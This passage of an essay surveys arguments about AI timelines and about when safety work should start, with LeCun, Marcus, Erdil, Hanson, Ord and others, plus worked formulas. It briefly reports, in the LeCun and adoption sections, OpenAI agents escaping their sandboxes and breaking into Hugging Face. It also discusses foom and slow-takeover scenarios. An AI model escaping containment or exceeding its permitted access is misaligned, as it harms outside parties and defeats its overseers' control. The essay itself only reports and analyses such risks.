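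On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave the test case of pushing a table, which also moves the things on it. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun's mistake is odd because the example is so similar to his own one about Mike and his bag.

LeCun has acknowledged part of this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says he had expected self-supervised learning to succeed first with video and was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text. He had spent at least ten years trying to do the same for video, which turned out to be much harder.

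### JEPA

Video is harder to predict than text because there are so many possible next frames. A language model can assign a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. But a greyscale frame of just 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^9864 possible versions, and nobody can calculate a useful distribution over them. Most of the differences between these versions don't matter anyway. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of a car approaching a red light. To predict what the car will do, a machine needs information about roads, gravity and traffic signals, but not about how the light will glint on the bonnet.

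LeCun's remedy comes from science. The gas law PV = nRT predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, amount and temperature, and ignores the position of every molecule. Planets that seem to reverse across the sky become easy to predict once an astronomer puts the Sun at the centre. In both cases somebody found a description that keeps what is predictable and drops the rest. LeCun wants networks to find such descriptions themselves, and calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works like this:

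1. An encoder network turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, s(x).
2. An encoder does the same for a later scene y, giving s(y).
3. A predictor network takes s(x), and an action a if there is one, and guesses s(y).
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error:

loss = ‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

Here P is the predictor, and the double bars measure the distance between its prediction and the actual s(y). The system doesn't generate the later scene itself, so the encoder can lower the loss by leaving out whatever the predictor can't predict, such as the flutter of leaves, while keeping the position of the car. The encoder could also lower the loss to zero by giving the same numbers for every scene, but the predictions would then be useless. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it by, for example, penalising encoders whose output varies too little from one scene to another.

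A trained JEPA that takes actions into account is a world model, so a program can use it to search for a good plan. LeCun also wants several layers, each dropping more detail and predicting further ahead than the one below. He says a pure language model can't search for a plan this way and has to be trained for every situation. Its makers pay experts to write good answers to common questions, but there are always more questions, and a system that had seemed brilliant can look "totally stupid" when it gets an unfamiliar one.

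JEPA is a sensible answer to a real problem, but it weakens the argument based on how much data a four-year-old sees. If a good learner throws away nearly all the detail in a video, the number of bytes reaching a child's eye is a poor measure of how much the child learns from them. There is some evidence that the design works. Meta's V-JEPA 2, trained in 2025 on more than a million hours of video, could plan simple movements for a robot arm, though language models can do a much wider range of tasks. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta after 12 years and raised about $1 billion for a company, AMI, to build world models.

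### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is mathematical. In slides from 2023 he said they were doomed because of how they write. Each token a model produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer away from anything correct, independently of the others, and that the answer can never recover. One token is safe with probability 1 − e and two in a row with probability (1 − e)², so an answer of n tokens is right with probability

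P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 500-token answer, roughly a page, will be right about once in 150 times. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the chance of getting a page right to 61%, but for ten pages the chance is again below 1%. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The formula follows from its assumptions, but neither assumption describes real models well. Errors aren't independent. A model with an average e of 0.01 might make all its errors in half of its answers, the ones to questions it doesn't understand, and none in the other half.

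Nor are errors final. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a probability c, at each token, of noticing and getting back on track. If p is the probability of being on track, it settles where departures balance returns:

p × e = (1 − p) × c, so p = c / (c + e)

If e is 0.01 and c is 0.05, the model is on track 83% of the time, whether it has written 500 tokens or 50,000. LeCun's formula is the special case where c is zero.

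DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a fair test of the formula, because its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its answers grew longer. Suppose the typical length went from 500 tokens to 5,000. If the model never corrected its mistakes, its per-token error rate e would have had to fall from 0.0037 to 0.00005, about a seventyfold improvement. More plausibly, it had learned to catch its mistakes, as its written reasoning shows. Noam Brown's observation that reasoning models do better the longer they think is even harder to reconcile with the formula, because the same network improves by writing more.

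Software agents can also correct themselves by running their code and reading the error message. Goedecke, a software engineer, recalls that in February 2025 agents "sort of worked" but often got stuck. A year later he began every change by giving the problem to an agent, and usually submitted the result after one round of edits. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and these tasks take far more than 500 tokens. Alpöge's proof is an extreme case. Lean rejects bad lines, so Claude could try again when it made a mistake. If it had instead made one uncorrectable error per million lines, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would have been about one in 24 million.

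LeCun now describes this kind of system too. He told Manyika that models which produce many candidates and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", though he considers this a very primitive kind of search, and that a program or a proof can be run and checked. The formula then applies only to pure LLMs, which the laboratories no longer rely on for hard problems. It is still a useful warning about work where nothing reveals a mistake, such as a long legal memo built on a false premise, because c is then close to zero.

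LeCun's dates have changed more than his views on methods. In 2017 he thought machines were decades from matching the brain, but by October 2024 he said human-level AI might take about ten years. In the conversation with Manyika, he says there is "no question" that machines will eventually match people in every field, but that this will take a few more conceptual breakthroughs. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years, a period that has not yet ended. He is no more worried than before. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. He answered that the agents had done what they were asked and that their sandboxes, the closed environments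 meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

### Marcus and Brooks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, which are programs that manipulate explicit rules and variables. In 2017 he told a United Nations summit that strong AI was "not nearly as close" as many believed (TelecomTV, *Reality check*). In a paper the following year, he wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall and listed ten problems, among them that networks needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations and could not be fully trusted.

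AI progress has not stalled, but Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks people have misread the result, which he calls "truly, genuinely amazing". An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. It also relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus says he predicted this in 2024, when he wrote that methods that depend on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

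That prediction has held up, and DeepSeek's difficulties with scoring prose support it. His comparison with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else, is much less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems also write software and summarise contracts. Even if Marcus is right that networks need symbolic help, that is a weak reason to expect a wait of decades. Lean already existed, and a company can connect a model to such a tool in months.

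Marcus has done better against the most excited forecasters. He recalls in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. It wasn't, and Musk now predicts that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars both times and got no reply. He does have a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and turning any published proof into a form a computer can check. The proof task looks close, since Claude helped write a new proof directly in Lean, but the book task does not.

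Other critics object that the proof is almost unreadable, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and Marcus repeated that figure, but Alpöge later admitted it was a joke and the real number was about 60,000. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the AI's work doesn't count as a proof because a proof has to give people insight. Even if they are right about what mathematics is for, a machine that reaches correct results by reasoning nobody can follow is not a reason to delay safety work.

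Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot company iRobot and used to run MIT's AI laboratory, distrusts forecasts without dates. In *Peer Review*, he says the opinions on his blog are worthwhile only if readers have found earlier ones to be right "in some way". On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every year since.

Brooks expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He thought that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not appear before 2048, and that one which understood people as well as a six-year-old does would not appear in his lifetime. None of these predictions has failed, but it is too early to give him much credit for them. His predictions about software were less successful. He expected the popular press to be reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over.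 He also expected a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and although one arrived roughly on time, it was a further development of deep learning.

Brooks's reasons come from building machines that have to work among people. He cited an interview in which Ng was asked whether self-driving cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to solve the problem. Brooks thinks handling unusual cases like this is most of the work. In September 2025 he argued that humanoid robots won't learn dexterity by watching videos, because hands depend on thousands of touch sensors and videos don't record touch. This is LeCun's objection applied to touch, and it suggests that Brooks's view has not changed much. His case is strongest for robots and offers less reassurance about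 AI that works only on a computer.

### Erdil on bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doesn't think the methods are a dead end. In April 2025, on Patel's podcast, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said they expected AI eventually to make the economy double every year or two, but didn't expect a machine that could replace any remote worker until 2045 or later. They thought the term "intelligence explosion" was as misleading as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did railways, farming, finance and much else that had to improve at the same time.

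Erdil disputes step 4 of the argument for urgency, in which AI speeds up AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says his main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the amount of computing hardware stays fixed and the amount of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces better AI, and the loop continues until ten years of progress fit into about six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario.

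His economic reason is that thinking and computing are complementary inputs, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. A bakery that hires a hundred times as many bakers and keeps the same oven will not sell a hundred times as much bread. A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose a share w of a research project goes on experiments that thinking can't shorten, and AI does the rest s times as fast. Then

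speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If experiments take half of a project's time, thinking a hundred times as fast makes the project only about twice as fast. If they take a tenth of the time, the project becomes about nine times as fast. When experiments take a fraction w of the time, even infinitely fast thinking can't speed up the project by more than a factor of 1/w. Much of the disagreement about step 4 is therefore about w, which outsiders can't easily observe. Better thinking might also reduce w, since a good researcher needs fewer experiments to reach the same answer.

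More hardware would loosen the limit, but Erdil thinks hardware can't keep growing at the recent pace either. New abilities have tended to arrive with very large increases in the computation used for training. If a training run costs a billion dollars and the price triples every year, it will cost as much as the world's annual output within eleven years. Spending growth has to slow long before then. If AI still lacks important abilities when that happens, they may take much longer to arrive than the past decade's trend suggests.

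Erdil uses an argument from evolution to explain why he expects some abilities to be missing. It builds on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the skills of a one-year-old. Evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years improving how animals see, move and pursue goals in a changing environment, so the brain does these things extremely well. People have done formal mathematics for only a few thousand years, and are probably rather bad at it compared with what is possible. Machines should therefore overtake people at mathematics long before they do at plumbing.

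As of late 2026, this looks like one of the better predictions in the dispute. It also means that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that a machine will soon do every job. But it doesn't clearly favour long timelines, because AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and reading graphs. If evolution had little time to improve those skills too, research could be among the easier jobs to automate, and physical jobs like plumbing could follow. Erdil's argument for long timelines would need research to depend heavily on older skills, such as keeping a long project on course or sensing which idea deserves an expensive experiment.

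His median estimate for full automation has moved somewhat, to 2040. He also expects that in 2027 AI will beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Either would be a sizeable advance in the older skills.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, argue that the delay comes after invention. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates three stages that move at different speeds: inventing a method, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can invent something in a few months, but a hospital may need years to trust it and reorganise its staff around it.

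The essay's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The benefits came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The essay describes a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did much worse in hospitals than its developer had claimed. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged cases the doctor already suspected. Discovering how badly the tool worked required studying it in real hospitals, which takes time.

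Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economic effects of AI will take decades, during which people can keep control and correct mistakes. Their claim is more about how the world responds to AI than about what AI can do in a laboratory. It would be consistent with very capable AI arriving in 2028 but not changing most workplaces until the 2040s.

So far, invention has run well ahead of use. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve the most famous problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor.

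Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their position in November 2025, when they published a list of shared views with their best-known opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides expected AI to pass most existing tests soon while still failing at some everyday tasks. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology. They therefore disagree partly about whether such an AI is coming, which the history of electric motors can't settle.

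In reply to the argument from slow adoption, Patel says that AI research needs very little adoption outside the laboratory. The people who invent a better model are also its first users, and they can change how they work the same day, without waiting for an outside institution such as a hospital to approve it. A model that is good only at AI research could still make AI more capable in general, because the methods it discovers apply widely. For example, the transformer began as a way to translate between languages, and researchers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. Patel imagines AI researchers compressing the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year.

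Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that this skips the difficult part, which is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat. Once that score exists, researchers can improve it quickly. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as log-perplexity on unseen text and how quickly a model masters a new video game. He also commissioned a comparison of training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and worked on it with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expert knowledge of any other field.

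This answers Narayanan and Kapoor well, at least for step 4, but it answers Erdil less well. A laboratory can adopt its own model in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the chips it needs to test a new way of filtering text. Patel's measures also cover fairly short tasks. Skill at a new video game may show how fast a model learns, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone would trust that model to run a clinical trial.

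Slow adoption may also protect people less than it seems to. A company that hasn't bought an AI system avoids that system's mistakes, but can still be attacked by one that somebody else runs. In July, agents that were supposed to be in a sandbox at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hadn't adopted them.

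## Whether safety work should wait until the date is clearer

Safety work may have to start now even if human-level AI is fifteen or twenty years away, because the work itself could take that long. How long it will take can't be learned from a forecast of AI progress. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years may still have good reason to wait, if the work is quick or if whatever people produce today will be useless by then.

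### Asteroids and aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, asks in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start on a solution if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He thinks the world would start an emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how much time it would need. The right time to start AI safety work likewise depends on both when advanced AI will arrive and how long the work will take, and Ng's remark about Mars leaves out the second.

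Russell has also told this as a joke, which TIME's *Stuart Russell* repeats. An alien civilisation e-mails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

Russell also thinks Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars is a poor one, because nobody is moving billions of people there, while laboratories are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

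The asteroid comparison shows that a distant date alone doesn't justify waiting, but it doesn't show that useful work on AI safety is possible yet. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit and estimate its mass decades ahead, so engineers would know roughly what they had to push. Nobody in 2019 could have given them comparable measurements of a machine due in 2069. The comparison therefore doesn't refute Ng's other claim, that people can't tell so early what useful work would look like.

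### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will never be clear signs that such AI is near, so people can't rely on them to agree when to start safety work. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley. Smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three real students, nobody did anything, even when they were coughing. Each student was glancing at the others to see whether they were reacting,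 and they all looked calm while they did this.

Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because most alarms are false. But an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no shared signal like an alarm, because someone will always be able to argue that the latest result was easier than it looked.

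Yudkowsky adds that even the people closest to an invention often can't tell that it is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because they are striking, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

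At one conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. One was scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%.

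A reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even after 50 failures or just before the 1 comes up. If AI arrives like that, people who wait for a clearer date won't get one until it is too late.

Much of this has held up since 2017. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no machine could hold a sensible conversation. Machines can now do that and prove famous conjectures, yet well-known researchers still disagree about how close AGI is. But he was too pessimistic about whether people would act without permission, since 1,100 employees signed July's letter while the signs were still in dispute.

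This argument has the same gap as Russell's. It shows that waiting for a signal is a bad plan if there is useful work to do in the meantime, but not that such work exists. Yudkowsky points to three research agendas published by 2017, and tells anyone who finds them worthless to spend two timed hours trying to think of something better. That would expose people who hadn't tried, but someone could try for two hours and still find nothing. Constantin's comment under the essay helps his case more. She thought AI was further off than he did, but wrote that MIRI and OpenAI were probably already doing relevant work, and that she didn't really disagree with him about the alarm.

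His advice for people who still prefer to wait is to devise the best safety scheme they can every six months, using the technology of the day, and publish it, however bad it is. This takes little enough effort to be worth doing, and people who plan to act later often keep postponing. In MIRI's early years, donors who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give next year when the time came.

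### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that AI safety work should wait. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), he writes that people have usually learned to control a technology by knowing in detail how it does concrete tasks, which nobody knows about advanced AI. He adds that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later than it can buy today.

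In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field of nuclear safety, but the effort would have been wasted. A later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes to dispute, makes the same point about the year 1500. Hanson also worries that if people raise the alarm decades early, the public will have learned to ignore it by the time the problem is acute. Studying AI also takes futurists away from other subjects.

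Hanson accepts that a few people should keep watch and tell everyone else when the problem gets close, but he objects to calls for much more than that. He said this in the discussion under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), which the writer Wei Dai wrote in reply to him.

The medieval comparison assumes that human-level AI is very far away. People in the year 1000 were more than nine centuries early and knew no atomic physics. Hanson himself says that building a field makes sense if the time it takes roughly matches the time until people need it, and that the idea becomes crazy only when the two differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. His objection therefore depends on when human-level AI will arrive, and in 2019 he thought it was at least a century away and perhaps several.

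His better argument concerns what he calls lumpiness, meaning how far progress depends on a few large discoveries. If it takes n discoveries of similar difficulty, one after another, and the average total wait is m years, the spread around that average (the standard deviation) is about

spread = m / √n

If AI is 200 years away on average and depends on a single discovery, the standard deviation is also 200 years, and there is about a 5% chance that AI arrives in the next ten. Hanson concedes that people should then act now, since even a 1-in-200 chance each year is quite high. But if AI needs a hundred smaller discoveries averaging two years each, the standard deviation is only 20 years. It is then practically impossible for AI to arrive in the next decade, and people can watch the discoveries accumulate and start safety work in time.

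Hanson thinks innovation usually resembles the second case. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, with no jump that dwarfed the rest. But smooth progress gives useful warning only if we know how far it has to go, and nobody has a list of the hundred discoveries. Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers to judge the distance, and in 2019 they all told him it was long. They no longer agree, and even LeCun now says a few more conceptual breakthroughs are needed.

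In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson argues that only a "foom" would justify a broad effort on AI risk straight away. In a foom, one small team's AI improves itself so fast that within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Otherwise, he expects ordinary checks such as competition, law and liability insurance to work. For example, he says that if an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to the right places, the firm would notice and replace it.

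Wei Dai replied that people could also lose control more slowly, without a foom. If safety makes an AI more expensive to build and run, the first human-level systems may be unsafe, and the safe ones may never catch up. AI could also take over the economy at a pace that is slow for machines but leaves people little time to solve the safety problem. Both scenarios assume that this problem takes a long time to solve, since otherwise people could deal with it when they saw the trouble start.

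### Which work can wait

In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Hanson claimed that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources people devote to them, not on how long they take. If so, the world can wait for warning signs and then spend heavily on safety work. Another commenter answered that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast.

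A third commenter offered a guess from software development:

output = time × log(number of programmers)

By this formula, it would take about 2,150 people working for three years to produce as much as ten people working for ten years (3 log n = 10 log 10). The formula can't be quite right, since the logarithm of one is zero and a lone programmer does produce something, but it illustrates how hard it can be to make up for lost time. The same commenter added that if the solution is one idea that a small team could have, the chance of finding it might rise in proportion to the number of teams, which would make starting late much less of a handicap.

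In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord begins with a reason to delay, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may later find that the approach was wrong, that others would have done the work anyway, or that newer tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

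Other kinds of work lose value if delayed. Changing course helps more when people do it early, and so does training, because they have longer to use the skills. Ord thought an hour spent early on persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later. He also argued for an early start on work with serial depth, meaning stages that have to follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper. He was least sure about this, since the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

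So in 2014 Ord agreed with Hanson about most technical research but not about building a field. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether the risk was real or persuade universities to take it seriously. His advice was for a time when expert surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away.

By March 2026 that distance had shrunk to about twelve years. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. By his earlier reasoning, twelve years favours specific research much more than thirty did. He also offers some evidence on how long a field takes to build. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the study of AI governance, and Ord didn't understand what Dafoe meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete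 for their time. If ten years is typical, following Hanson's rule of building a field just before using it means starting about ten years before the field is needed.

Ord rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He expects it to clear only when the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He compares politicians who pick whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts also think it may not. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July interview with him, lists common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

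But Ord also thinks that people who already work on AI safety may be too quick to give up on slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that such AI arrives within that time, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have had if AI weren't coming. If someone thought a project of five to ten years was their best option, he guesses that it still would be about half the time. He would avoid work that depends on the details of 2026, such as which companies lead or who governs America, because those may be quite different by 2035.

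### Byrnes on a route nobody can see

Hanson's objection is about aiming at the wrong target, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks most of his own field is doing that. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, and estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect them to. He still wants people to prepare "way ahead of time".

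He reasons from the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which invented farming and rockets without any change to its design, although evolution never trained it for either. He concludes that a far better learning method than today's must exist, and he expects somebody to find it, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he adds "who knows really". He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system using that method to human level. Going from a version that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one might take anywhere from no time to 30 person-years of research, and 30 person-years would take a team of ten three years.

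These guesses are far outside what most researchers believe. If they are even roughly right, progress in language models is weak evidence about the date, and warning signs may appear only a year or two before the danger. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the success of language models is the only reason to expect AI soon. Without it, the commenter saw no reason to expect a better method within ten years, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time and still haven't worked out how it works.

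Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) partly answers this good objection to Byrnes's dates. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted s years has a probability of s / (s + t) of lasting t more. Language models of the current kind have gone nine years without a successor of equal importance, so the rule gives a 50% chance of such a successor within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. The rule is crude and ignores how AI works, and a new method as important as the last might still fall short of human level. But a person would need actual knowledge to be confident that the chance is much lower.

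Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to someone who thought progress might stall for 30 years. He agrees that there is no guarantee it will continue, but says safety work shouldn't wait for one, just as people insure their houses without any guarantee of a fire.

He also suggests what to work on. He expects brain-like systems to learn continually and to have explicit reward functions, which score what happens to them as pleasure and pain do for people. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes the design of those functions as a distinct, unsolved problem. People can study it before such systems are finished.

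Much of Byrnes's work could be of little use if he is wrong about which kind of machine will be built, as could much of the work on language models if he is right. Some early research has remained useful for a different kind of machine, however. Developers now train chatbots with descendants of the video-clip method that Amodei's group used in 2017, and DeepSeek used one in the last stage of training R1.

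### A worked example

Suppose that AI arrives in 5 years with probability 0.2, in 15 years with probability 0.3, or in 40 years with probability 0.5, and that a safety programme takes 10 years. The world can start the programme now or in 10 years, when researchers might have better tools.

| Plan | Finished in year | AI in 5 years (0.2) | AI in 15 years (0.3) | AI in 40 years (0.5) | Chance of being ready |
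|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, takes 10 years | 10 | too late | ready | ready | 0.8 |
| Start in ten years, takes 10 years | 20 | too late | too late | ready | 0.5 |
| Start in ten years, takes 3 years | 13 | too late | ready | ready | 0.8 |

Although the most likely date is 40 years away, delay lowers the chance of finishing safety work in time by 0.3, because the work would no longer be ready if AI arrived in year 15. Waiting doesn't make the date much clearer either. By year 10, people know that AI didn't arrive in year 5, but not whether it will come in year 15 or year 40. The chance of year 15 has risen to 0.3 / 0.8, or about 38%, and a ten-year programme started then would finish too late for it.

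The last row makes the plausible assumption that waiting shortens the programme to three years, in which case delay does no harm. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier. He gave this as a reason to expect AI sooner, but safety researchers get better tools too.

Starting now also leaves some spare time. A ten-year programme that starts in year 5 finishes in year 15, just in time, so the world could safely wait five years if it knew these dates and nothing overran. But Russell uses the asteroid to argue that nobody knows how long the work will take. If the programme turned out to need twelve years, it would have to start by year 3.

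Early work may also miss its target. Let v be the chance that work started now still fits the AI that arrives, and suppose people find out by year 10 and start again if it doesn't. Then

chance of being ready = 0.5 + 0.3v

If v is 1, this is the 0.8 in the table. If v is 0.1, a value loosely based on Ord's 2014 estimate, it falls to 0.53, and the world has paid for a ten-year programme to gain three percentage points. That might still be worth the money if the alternative is extinction, but Hanson could reasonably ask what else the money would have bought. People who refuse to start again have a chance of only 0.08.

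Neither plan helps if AI arrives in five years. That possibility is a reason to work faster on systems that already exist, such as sandboxes that don't leak, not to begin a ten-year programme. People who argue for urgency often use the chance of a very early arrival to justify what they already planned to do. In the example, the long programme is better only if AI arrives at the middle date.

More generally, if the programme takes L years when it starts now, and L′ years after a wait of W years, then

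gain from starting now = v × P(AI arrives between year L and year W + L′)

Step 7 therefore requires three conditions besides lead time. There must be a real chance that AI arrives in that window, which is early but still late enough for the work to help. The work must take serial time that more people or better tools can't shorten later, and it must stay useful when the machines change. In the example, removing any one of these conditions reduces the gain from 0.3 to zero.

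## How much recent progress came from prediction and how much from reinforcement learning

Whether AI keeps improving at its recent pace depends partly on what caused the recent gains. Laboratories have trained large models to predict text since about 2020, but they began large-scale reinforcement learning on those models only in 2024. If most of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, some of them may be a one-time benefit of adopting it. Until late 2026, outsiders could do little more than guess how much each method contributed, because the leading American companies kept secret how well their models predicted text. OpenAI published its record on 22 November, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

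### What log-perplexity measures

Both companies reported log-perplexity, the average loss per token, on text the model did not see in training. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms.

If the average loss is L, e^−L is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave the right token. The inverse, e^L, is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from an account of Anthropic's reply by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

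| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 2.08 | 48% |

OpenAI's loss figures use natural logarithms. In base 2, a loss of 0.99 would mean a typical probability of 50%. Dividing the losses by 0.693 converts them to bits, giving 1.43 bits per token for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A compression program that used the models' predictions could therefore store 1,000 tokens in about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and 1,100 with Astra. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor. He thinks most other methods harness the intelligence that this process creates.

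The gain from 37% to 47% compounds over a passage, so Astra assigns an average 100-token stretch of the test text a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does.

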